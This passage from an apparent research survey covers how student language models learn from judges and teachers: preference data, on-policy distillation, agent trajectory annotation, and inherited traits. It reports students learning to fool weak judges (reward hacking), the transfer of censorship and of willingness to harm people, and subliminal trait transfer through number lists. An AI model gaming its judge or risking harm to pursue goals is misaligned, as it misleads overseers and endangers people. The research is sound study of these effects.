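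But preferring a larger model's answer can make the student worse. This happened when answers from Qwen's 72B model were preferred over those from its 32B or 14B model. Both answers were probably much better than the student's own, and during training the student became less likely to write either.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tests a method related to DPO on Llama-3.1-8B and reports larger gains with a stronger judge. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced GPT-4o as annotator, the student's gain was 62% as large on one length-corrected comparison and 45% as large on another. Part of the difference may come from the evaluation, if the evaluating judge favours answers that resemble GPT-4o's.

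Training a model to judge can make its size matter less. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a trained Qwen2.5 annotator with 0.5 billion parameters matched human choices 62.5% of the time, and one with 7 billion did so 65.7% of the time. Agreement rose much more steeply with size among Lee and colleagues' untrained labellers.

A judge can also give a wrong verdict when its internal activity contains the information needed for the right one. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a *probe*, a small classifier that reads this activity. On pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, 53% of the verdicts were right, and a student trained on those verdicts chose the better answer in 46% of test pairs. Training on the probe's labels instead raised the student's score to 79%, close to the 83% it reached with correct labels. The test had only 80 pairs,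 and on more ordinary pairs the probe's advantage was under two percentage points.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with GPT-OSS-20B. The judges checked medical and scientific answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and two small student models learned from the results by reinforcement learning. When the judges wrote a critique before the verdict, the larger judge produced the better student in 15 of 16 comparisons, mostly by a small margin. When they gave the verdict first, the larger judge's student was better in three of eight comparisons, worse in four and equal in one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict.

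In their experiments, GPT-OSS-20B judged less accurately when it rated answers from 0 to 10 instead of marking each criterion true or false, but the student did better with the ratings in seven of eight comparisons. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when they all receive the same score, and ratings produced fewer ties.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why ties and near-ties matter. The *reward variance* measures how far apart the scores are for answers the student is likely to write:

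$$\text{Var}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim p_\theta}\bigl[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\bigr]$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that training is slow when the reward model's scores for the student's answers vary little, even if it ranks every pair correctly. A judge that scores all of a weak student's answers between −0.90 and −0.88, and excellent answers at 0.9, teaches that student almost nothing. The same judge may suit a stronger student whose scores are more spread out, so the best judge depends on the student, as the best annotator does.

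### Students that learn to fool the judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when the student keeps writing new answers and is trained to raise the judge's scores. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 students on school arithmetic, using judges that saw the student's solution but not the correct answer. The 0.5-billion-parameter student solved 33% of the test problems before training. In the table, AUC is the chance, at the start of training, that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

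| Judge | AUC | Student's accuracy after training | Answers judge accepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 9% | 68% → 100% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 11% | 60% → 91% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 33% | 47% → 58% |

Better judges did less harm, but none clearly raised this student's accuracy, and neither did rewarding only correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter student did gain about five points from correct-answer rewards, but almost nothing from the best judge. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one solution that was right at every step until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

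A judge with an AUC of 0.84 still makes errors, and reinforcement learning exploits them. A mistake that is rare on the student's first answers becomes common if the student can learn to provoke it, so errors that look random in a fixed dataset may not stay random. Wang used small students, no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and judges that gave a yes or no without reasoning, all of which may have made the problem worse. Where a verifier exists, a model's judgment can be unnecessary. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports better arithmetic results from verified answers alone than from verified answers combined with a reward model's scores.

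### A score for every token

A preference says nothing about which part of an answer was good. On-policy distillation, which Bao and colleagues used to compare teachers of different sizes, gives more detail, because the teacher scores every token of the student's own answer. Training lowers the *reverse* KL divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr]$$

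where $p_\theta$ is the student's distribution and $q$ the teacher's. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is $\log 10=2.3$. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the token earns a reward of 0.47. Ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's tokens and penalises the student for missing what the teacher would write. The reverse divergence penalises it for writing what the teacher would not.

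The student therefore learns from its own mistakes, which seldom appear in a teacher's text. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.169 on a medical benchmark before training. Its score rose to 0.215 when a teacher that could see the rubric scored the student's own answers, but fell to 0.154 when the student trained on answers the teacher wrote.

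Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which Kevin Lu wrote in October 2025, measured the computation required. Lu first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 answers from QwQ-32B, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. Lu extrapolated that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On-policy distillation took about a ninth of the computation if the SFT answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if a 32B teacher still had to write them. The teacher used for on-policy distillation was actually the finished Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32B model.

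The Qwen team had reported a similar saving in compute. Reinforcement learning raised their student's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison excludes the compute used to create the teacher. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

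The teacher need not be stronger than the student in every respect. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. They then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general prompts. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose to 41%.

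### When a strong teacher's scores are uninformative

A token's probability measures how predictable it is to the teacher, not whether it is correct. In one of Lu's examples, the problem is to say how many ice cubes remain whole in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as pure arithmetic. A 235-billion-parameter teacher penalised the words that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what came before.

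Over whole answers, token scores may carry almost no information about correctness. *DiffGate* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B disagreed with a 1.7-billion-parameter student about equally on right and wrong mathematical solutions, and that the largest disagreements were often on ordinary words. On code, disagreement was only slightly higher for wrong solutions (0.55 against 0.48 per token). In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher's likelihood had an AUC of 0.35 on a fixed set of student answers, worse than guessing, while rubric-based scores reached 0.90.

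A strong teacher can also do badly when it has to continue a weak student's text. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a teacher took over student solutions at various points. The more of a wrong solution it was given, the less often it reached the right answer. The student is then learning from the teacher's next-token probabilities in a situation the teacher handles badly. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a technical cause of misleading scores. If the two models split the same word into different tokens, the teacher may give good text a low score.

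Even good advice may not suit the student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a teacher's advantage at a given point as

$$\text{Adv}=\sum_k q_k s_k-\sum_k p_k s_k$$

where $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $k$, and $s_k$ is the chance of reaching a correct answer after it. Suppose a student is equally likely to start a problem by factoring, which it completes correctly 80% of the time, or with calculus, which it completes 20% of the time. A teacher that is good at calculus gives that route a probability of 0.9. Its advantage is $0.26-0.50=-0.24$, so following it would make the student worse, at least until the student learned calculus.

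These problems help explain why the strongest teacher sometimes fails. It failed in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where a teacher's usefulness depended on whether its scores separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 200 updates reduced the distillation loss by an average of 25% when the teachers were larger models, and by 96% when they were made by giving the student itself further reinforcement learning. The loss measures how closely the student matches its teacher, not how well it solves problems, and a teacher that started as the student is easier to match.

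Most proposed remedies also check the whole answer. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops correct answers that the teacher scores as unlikely and wrong answers that it scores as likely. *DiffGate* uses the teacher only on failed answers, whereas *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses it throughout successful answers and only on the opening of failed ones. For tasks without a verifier, *OPD Before RL* (2026) starts with token scores from a teacher that can see the rubric. Once the student stops improving, training switches to reinforcement learning, with a judge scoring the student's complete answers against the same rubric.

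## Annotating the experience of agents

On-policy distillation is harder when the student is an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as a terminal or a web browser. An agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, so one bad action can change everything that follows. *Experience data* consists of trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions and their results, and any annotations on them.

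### One trajectory, five annotations

Suppose a script called report.py adds up a shop's sales. It has stopped working because someone renamed a column in the data file, sales.csv. A student agent tries to repair the script.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run report.py | Error: no column "total" |
| 2 | Change "total" to "amount" in report.py | Nothing printed |
| 3 | Run report.py | Error: no column "amount" |
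| 4 | Print the first line of sales.csv | date, item, revenue |
| 5 | Stop and report that the data is missing | Task failed |

Before the student starts, an annotator can write the *task*: the request, the broken script, the data file and a test that checks the printed total. It can also supply a *demonstration* by doing the task itself, for example by printing the column names, changing "total" to "revenue" and running the script.

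After the student's attempt, the annotator can write an *instruction* that fits something the student did. For example, step 4 correctly carries out the instruction "Find out which columns sales.csv contains," even though it does not repair the script. The annotator can also give a *verdict on each step*, marking steps 2 and 5 as harmful and the others as useful. Or it can write a *correction*, replacing the guess in step 2 with a command that prints the column names, and let the student continue from there.

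Supervised fine-tuning can use all five with nearly the same loss as before:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's reasoning and action at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the task and everything that happened before step $t$. The weight $w_t$ is 1 for steps the student should learn to produce and 0 for steps it should only read. The terminal's output is part of $h_t$, but the student does not learn to predict it. If a developer sets $w_2$ to 0, the student does not learn to make the bad guess, but the guess stays in the record, so the student can still learn to recover from it.

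Luo and colleagues also record how each action changed the environment, because the reply may not show it. Step 2, for example, changes the script, but the terminal prints nothing.

### Four teachers on the same terminal tasks

Demonstrations are the most common of these annotations, and developers usually get them from the strongest agent they can afford. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a good choice.

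Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn questions from Stack Overflow into terminal exercises. It wrote the instruction, the files, a reference solution and the tests in that order, so that each part could build on the earlier ones. They kept a task only if its reference solution passed its tests in a fresh container. Four teacher models then attempted the tasks through the same simple interface. The researchers selected about 8,100 tasks that all four had solved, and trained two Qwen3 students on each teacher's successful trajectories. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 2.5% and the 32-billion-parameter one 3.4%.

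| Teacher | Own score | Turns per trajectory | Actions after a relevant look | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Every teacher helped, but the weakest solver trained the best students and the strongest solver trained the worst.

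DeepSeek's trajectories are the longest, and students might be learning from the additional mistakes and recoveries that longer trajectories contain. To test this, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then trained one set of students on its shortest success at each task and another on its longest. The shortest successes averaged 8.9 turns and the longest 12.2, but students trained on the longest did slightly worse (12.7% against 13.9% for the 32B). Yang and colleagues also removed every task on which any teacher had met an error message, which left 1,700. DeepSeek's 32B student still scored 19.1%, while the other teachers' students fell to between 10.5% and 15.4%.

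These tests provide stronger evidence about error recovery than about trajectory length. All the trajectories in the first test were much longer than Claude's, so it cannot show whether fewer than four turns is too short. In the error-free set, DeepSeek's trajectories were still the longest, at 5.4 turns against Claude's 2.9, and each extra turn gives the student another example of what to do next.

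### Looking before acting

Yang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success to *environment-grounded supervision*. DeepSeek often lists a directory, reads a file or checks an output before it goes on, whereas Claude tends to make a few direct edits that turn out to be right. A student that copies Claude learns to edit without checking first but lacks Claude's ability to get such edits right.

They measure this habit with the *targeted observation ratio*, the share of actions the agent takes after looking at the same file or directory. In the example, the agent acts on report.py in steps 1 to 3 without having looked at it, so the ratio is 0 out of 3. If it had printed the script first, the ratio would be 3 out of 3. The measure is crude. The repair depends on seeing the first line of sales.csv, but printing that line before editing report.py might not count because the files differ.

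Other experiments support the explanation more directly. Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek's trajectories whole but gave zero weight to turns in which the agent only looked at something. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%. Because this also removed about 40% of the turns the students learned from, the researchers ran another test that removed a smaller number of turns, which was the same in each condition. The 32B student scored 17.2% without some of the turns spent viewing files that the agent later used, 19.7% without some of the other viewing turns, and 19.1% without viewing turns chosen at random. The kind of viewing turn therefore matters as well as the number of turns, though by only two or three points.

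Claude's poor results as a teacher came largely from a habit that a prompt could change. When Yang and colleagues told it to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything, its ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student improved from about 15% to 19.5%, close to the 20.6% of DeepSeek's student. Claude also solved more of the tasks itself, 95.4% instead of 88.7%.

Students seem to adopt their teacher's way of working. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the sequences of actions that coding agents use, including SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 0 (identical habits) to 1 (nothing in common), the student was 0.25 from its teacher, while different generations of the same model family were 0.52 apart. The most distinctive habit of both teacher and student was running a test straight after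 creating a file. This is only one pair, but it is consistent with the idea that students learn a procedure as well as a solution from trajectories.

### What matching the tasks leaves out

Yang and colleagues matched the tasks across teachers, so a stronger teacher could not gain an advantage by supplying more solutions. Strong annotators did have that advantage in Kajitsuka and colleagues' puzzles.

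That benefit would probably have been small for these tasks. Claude solved 88.7% of roughly 15,000 tasks, and DeepSeek seems to have solved about 84%, since its full set contains 12,800 successes and 2,500 failures. The gap between them on Terminal-Bench itself is thirty points, so a dataset of tasks that hard might well favour Claude, especially with the prompt that makes it look first.

Claude may also have been more valuable as the writer of the tasks. The 32B student scored 24.3% after training on about 15,000 DeepSeek trajectories on Claude's tasks. It scored between 17.2% and 19.9% after training on each of three samples of the same size from Nemotron-Terminal, an existing dataset whose trajectories also came from DeepSeek.

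### Why copied demonstrations fail

A good teacher would have read the column names first, so its demonstration does not show what to do after a wrong guess. A student trained only on such demonstrations has no example to follow once it guesses wrong. Because the situation is unfamiliar, the student is more likely to err again, and each new error takes it further from anything the teacher did.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, use a standard result from 2011 to show how fast this can grow. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, and the student departs from the teacher with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step while it is in situations the teacher visits. In the worst case, a departure at step $t$ spoils all $H-t$ steps after it, so the expected number of extra errors can reach

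$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t)=\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

If the student departs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself, the bound is only $H\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two bounds are 1.9 and 0.2 errors for 20 steps, and 7.8 and 0.4 errors for 40 steps.

This is a reason to train the student on its own attempts, but it does not guarantee that doing so will work. The smaller bound assumes that the student rarely errs in the situations it reaches, which is what the training has to achieve. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe their result as conditional.

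### Correcting the earliest mistake

In *SCoRe*, a method by Lyu and colleagues, the student first learns the basic routine from full demonstrations of a fifth of the tasks. It then attempts the others alone. When it fails, the annotator reads the whole trajectory, finds the earliest error and rewrites only that step, and the student continues from there. The annotator repeats this if the student goes wrong again, up to five times. Lyu and colleagues keep a corrected trajectory only if the student reaches the right final answer. Most of the text they train on is the student's own, because the annotator rewrites only the wrong steps.

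The student then trains with reinforcement learning, starting just before its original error, which shortens the task. It receives a large reward for solving the task, a smaller one for matching the annotator's correction, and a very small one for only avoiding the error.

The annotator in the table is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The reasoning scores are averages over eight benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, and the search scores are averages over four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B.

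| Training | Reasoning | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Copied demonstrations | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Copied demonstrations, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.2 | 25.8 |
| Corrections | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Corrections, then reinforcement learning from the error | 52.3 | 30.5 |
| The annotator itself | 51.1 | 27.3 |

Corrections beat copying by about three points, even though Lyu and colleagues had set aside half of the corrected trajectories for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced most of the remaining improvement and raised both students above their annotator. A correction also takes few tokens, about 800 for a mathematics problem and 1,300 for a search when one correction was enough.

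Lyu and colleagues argue that a weaker annotator would mainly produce less data, because the student seldom reaches the right answer after a bad correction. They did not test this. The argument applies only to tasks with known answers, and a student can occasionally succeed despite bad advice.

### Leaving out the bad steps

Correction requires the annotator to work alongside the student. Choosing which steps to learn from in existing trajectories is simpler, and even failed trajectories contain a surprising amount worth learning. When Yang and colleagues trained the 32B student on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed trajectories, it scored 16.1%, slightly more than it did after training on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones. The 8B student gained almost nothing from the failed trajectories, reaching 3.5%.

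Slinko and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the harmful steps in such failures. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts at software repairs and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every step of the failures, for $660. Steps it judged harmful stayed in the record with zero weight, while those it judged merely unnecessary kept their full weight. Keeping the full weight of unnecessary steps seems sensible, given how much worse Yang and colleagues' students did without the turns in which the agent only looked.

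| Training data for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Successes only | 30.9% |
| Successes and whole failures | 28.5% |
| Successes and failures without harmful steps | 32.2% |

The gain over using successes alone is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Changing only the random seed of a training run can shift the result by about as much, so the evidence for a benefit is modest. When Slinko and colleagues trained on failures alone, leaving out the harmful steps again helped, by 1.1 points.

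Compared with human labels on 444 steps, the judge found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Using it on the successful trajectories as well lowered the score to 29.4%, perhaps because false alarms are more common when there are few real mistakes. A more capable judge might help considerably, but Slinko and colleagues used only one judge.

### Testing advice by replaying the student

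Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, measured how often a teacher's advice helps or harms an agent. In each of 1,000 failed trajectories, they replaced one of the student's actions with the teacher's and let the student finish. When they made the change where teacher and student disagreed most, 31% of the attempts improved, compared with 6% when they chose the place at random. But in the two environments that give partial scores, 19% of the changes at points of disagreement made the result worse.

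*FutureBridge-OPD* tests each piece of the teacher's advice before training the student on it. It finds the turn where the teacher rates the student's action lowest, replays all the earlier actions to return the environment to that point, and takes the teacher's action instead. The student then continues for three more turns. The method counts the tokens the student writes in those turns to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. It keeps the teacher's action if there are more of these tokens than there were after the student's own action.

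With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the average success rate on household, shopping and science tasks was 35%, compared with 18% for ordinary on-policy distillation. The next-best method, which starts the student near the end of successful trajectories and gradually makes it do more of each task, reached 27%.

Choosing where to intervene seems to matter more than testing the advice. In the household environment, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 74.1% with the full method, 71.9% without the test and 62.3% when the teacher intervened at a random turn. The test's two-point benefit is smaller than the variation between training runs. The benefit may be small because the test measures whether the student then acts more as the teacher would, rather than whether it succeeds.

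Chen and colleagues also compared two teachers in these experiments. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on the household tasks solved 80% of them, while the 32-billion-parameter model, without that training, solved 50%. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 74.1% on these tasks with the smaller teacher and 48.3% with the larger. On the shopping tasks, it reached 66.3% with the smaller teacher and 50.0% with the larger. Unlike in the terminal study, the teacher that was better at the task trained the better student, even though it was smaller.

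Replaying a trajectory works in a simulator or a fresh container. It is much harder on a live website, where the agent may already have sent a message or bought something.

### Writing the instruction afterwards

Corrections, verdicts and replays all start from a task, and annotators often write poor ones. An annotator that sees only the front page of a website may ask the agent to delete a forum post that does not exist, and it cannot ask about a user whose name appears only several pages in. In relabelling, the agent explores first and the annotator then writes an instruction to fit what the agent did, so the instruction is known to be possible. The idea goes back to *hindsight experience replay*, a 2017 method that turns a failed attempt into a successful one by changing its goal.

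A single round of labelling leaves many mismatches, because aimless clicking seldom amounts to a sensible task. In *BAGEL*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024) had one PaLM 2 model explore, describe the result as an instruction, attempt that instruction, describe the new attempt, and so on for up to five rounds. They put the resulting demonstrations in the model's prompt rather than training on them. On ten difficult tasks with small web pages, the model scored 46.8 without demonstrations, 53.0 with demonstrations labelled once and 61.0 with demonstrations from repeated rounds. Removing the wrong demonstrations by hand raised the score another seven points, so the model's own filter had missed a good deal. Exploration can also be narrow, as when every demonstration of booking a flight was for December.

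*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu et al., 2024) used relabelled exploration to train a student. The annotator, Llama-3.1-70B, browses in the role of a particular kind of user for up to 40 actions. After every four actions, it tries to write an instruction that covers everything so far, and it abandons the session if no instruction fits. This works because complicated tasks normally consist of simpler ones, so a session whose opening makes no sense as a task is unlikely to become one. The annotator then rewrites each action to suit the finished instruction, since someone who knew the goal would have taken a more direct route.

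Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,700 demonstrations from five websites raised its score from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena, a benchmark that uses the same five sites. Training it on demonstrations from fifteen other websites raised its score only to 9.5%. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowledge of particular sites, which a developer can collect again for each new site an agent has to use.

A student can also learn from its own exploration and labels. When Llama-3.1-8B did all the annotator's work, its WebArena score rose 4 points, from 1% to 5%, compared with 15 points when the 70B model was the annotator. Better labels may not explain the whole gap, because a weak explorer sees less of a website and may produce fewer usable demonstrations. In each case a single model explored, wrote the instructions and judged them, so it is unclear from this comparison which of those jobs needs the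 larger model.

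## What the student inherits besides skill

Besides skill and working habits, a student model can inherit its annotator's factual errors, style, values and political viewpoints. It can also inherit traits that leave no visible sign in the training text.

### Errors and style

A student may repeat an annotator's mistake on new questions. Gemini models, for example, sometimes express doubt that the year is 2026. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 general prompts. The trained model showed this error when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when answers to the same prompts came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers mixed the two sets at random, the error weakened roughly in proportion to the drop in Gemini's share of the answers.

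Students also inherit their annotator's style, which is usually easy to notice. Early students copied ChatGPT's layout and tone, and later ones can copy how an annotator expresses emotion. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Arthur Conmy used Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts expressed milder distress in the same situation, even though a judge had first removed every answer with a trace of negative emotion. If many developers use the same few annotators, their models will also grow more alike. Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that this could make the models worse at unfamiliar tasks.

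### Values and viewpoints

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, gave three annotators the same templates for reports and memos that present concern for animals as good practice. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 documents from each. On a 26-question test of how well a model considers animals' interests, the student scored 46.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast's. Without this training, it scored about 10%.

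This is weak evidence that students absorb an annotator's own values. All three annotators were instructed to favour animals, so Gemini may just have followed the instructions best. Each score comes from a single training run, and the judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own documents. The effect of such documents can also fade. In another experiment, a student trained on documents scored 76.8%, but only 52.2% after ordinary instruction training on 5,000 examples.

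A July 2026 test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models, found no transfer of political censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, CTGT's Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens answers about subjects sensitive in China. Financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT therefore has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is safe, although the models it sells do not use Chinese models.

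To separate censorship from general caution, Yu and colleagues paired each question about China with a similar one about another country. One pair covers the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Judges from four American laboratories rated each answer's censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 political pairs, they rated DeepSeek's answers about China 45.5 points more censored than its answers about other countries. The gap for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.4 points before the financial training and −1.4 after it.

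### Whether narrow data explains the result

Financial questions give an annotator little to censor, so the narrowness of the data is an obvious explanation. An experiment with broader data seems to support it. Conmy trained the base model Llama-3.2-3B on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to the 20,000 general prompts. On questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, this annotator denies about 44% of the documented facts. The student denied about 35%, compared with 1% for the base model. A filter found only four answers that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and Conmy removed them before training.

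But the two experiments differ in more than the breadth of their data. CTGT's student, GPT-OSS-120B, had already learned how to answer political questions, whereas Conmy's was a small base model learning to answer questions of every kind from a censored annotator. DeepSeek's text may also have changed GPT-OSS-120B very little, since a version of the student trained on its own corrected reasoning did just as well at finance. Conmy adds that the transfer may have come from answers about politics in general, which a filter for China would miss. Training the same student on both broad and narrow data from one censored annotator would help to separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

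A student can inherit its annotator's willingness to risk harm even from narrow data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They then trained students with different base models on these answers and tested them in scenarios where an agent must choose between its objective and human safety. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious version and 31.0% after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

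The effect was weaker with annotators made from a Mistral model, and the Granite students then hardly differed. The annotator's attitude also didn't consistently affect whether students refused harmful requests. Tang and Yen trained their annotators to differ, so ordinary annotators may pass on less. Still, a developer can't assume that correct answers on a harmless subject will transfer only knowledge of that subject.

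### Subliminal learning

Answers to science questions contain reasoning that might reveal the annotator's attitudes. But in 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. In one version, they told the teacher that it loved wolves and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the wolf instruction, and asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. With Qwen2.5-7B and its default prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose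 from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Transfer was strongest when this set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA, but that seems too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced it while training every parameter of a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

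### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model, and they gave a mathematical reason. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its own parameters change by

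$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If $\Delta$ was itself a training step towards the trait, the student usually moves towards the trait as well.

A toy model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its preference for wolves is $b$. The teacher raises $b$ to 1, so its number output becomes 1. A student that learns to match this output raises both parameters to 0.5 and acquires half the teacher's preference for wolves. If the student were a different model whose number output is $a-b$, matching the same output would raise $a$ to 0.5 and lower $b$ to −0.5, reducing the student's preference for wolves.

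The proof covers one small step, while real students take many steps on sampled text. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the mechanism in actual language models. They measured the average change that the teacher's instruction makes to its internal activity, which gives a direction called a *steering vector*. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in a similar direction, and undoing the shift removed more than half of the trait. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its student acquired almost none of the trait. This also helps explain why some preferences, such as those for giraffes and frogs, do not transfer. Adding the vectors for those animals to the model did not change its preference.

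### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. They trained many students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on sequences from teachers without one. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and how much more probability those students gave it than their matched controls did. Pythia and OLMo are two families of open models.

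| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer is much stronger when the annotator and student share a base model, but it can also occur when they don't. Most of the Pythia models had only 160 million parameters, and transfer between different ones was often strongest after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

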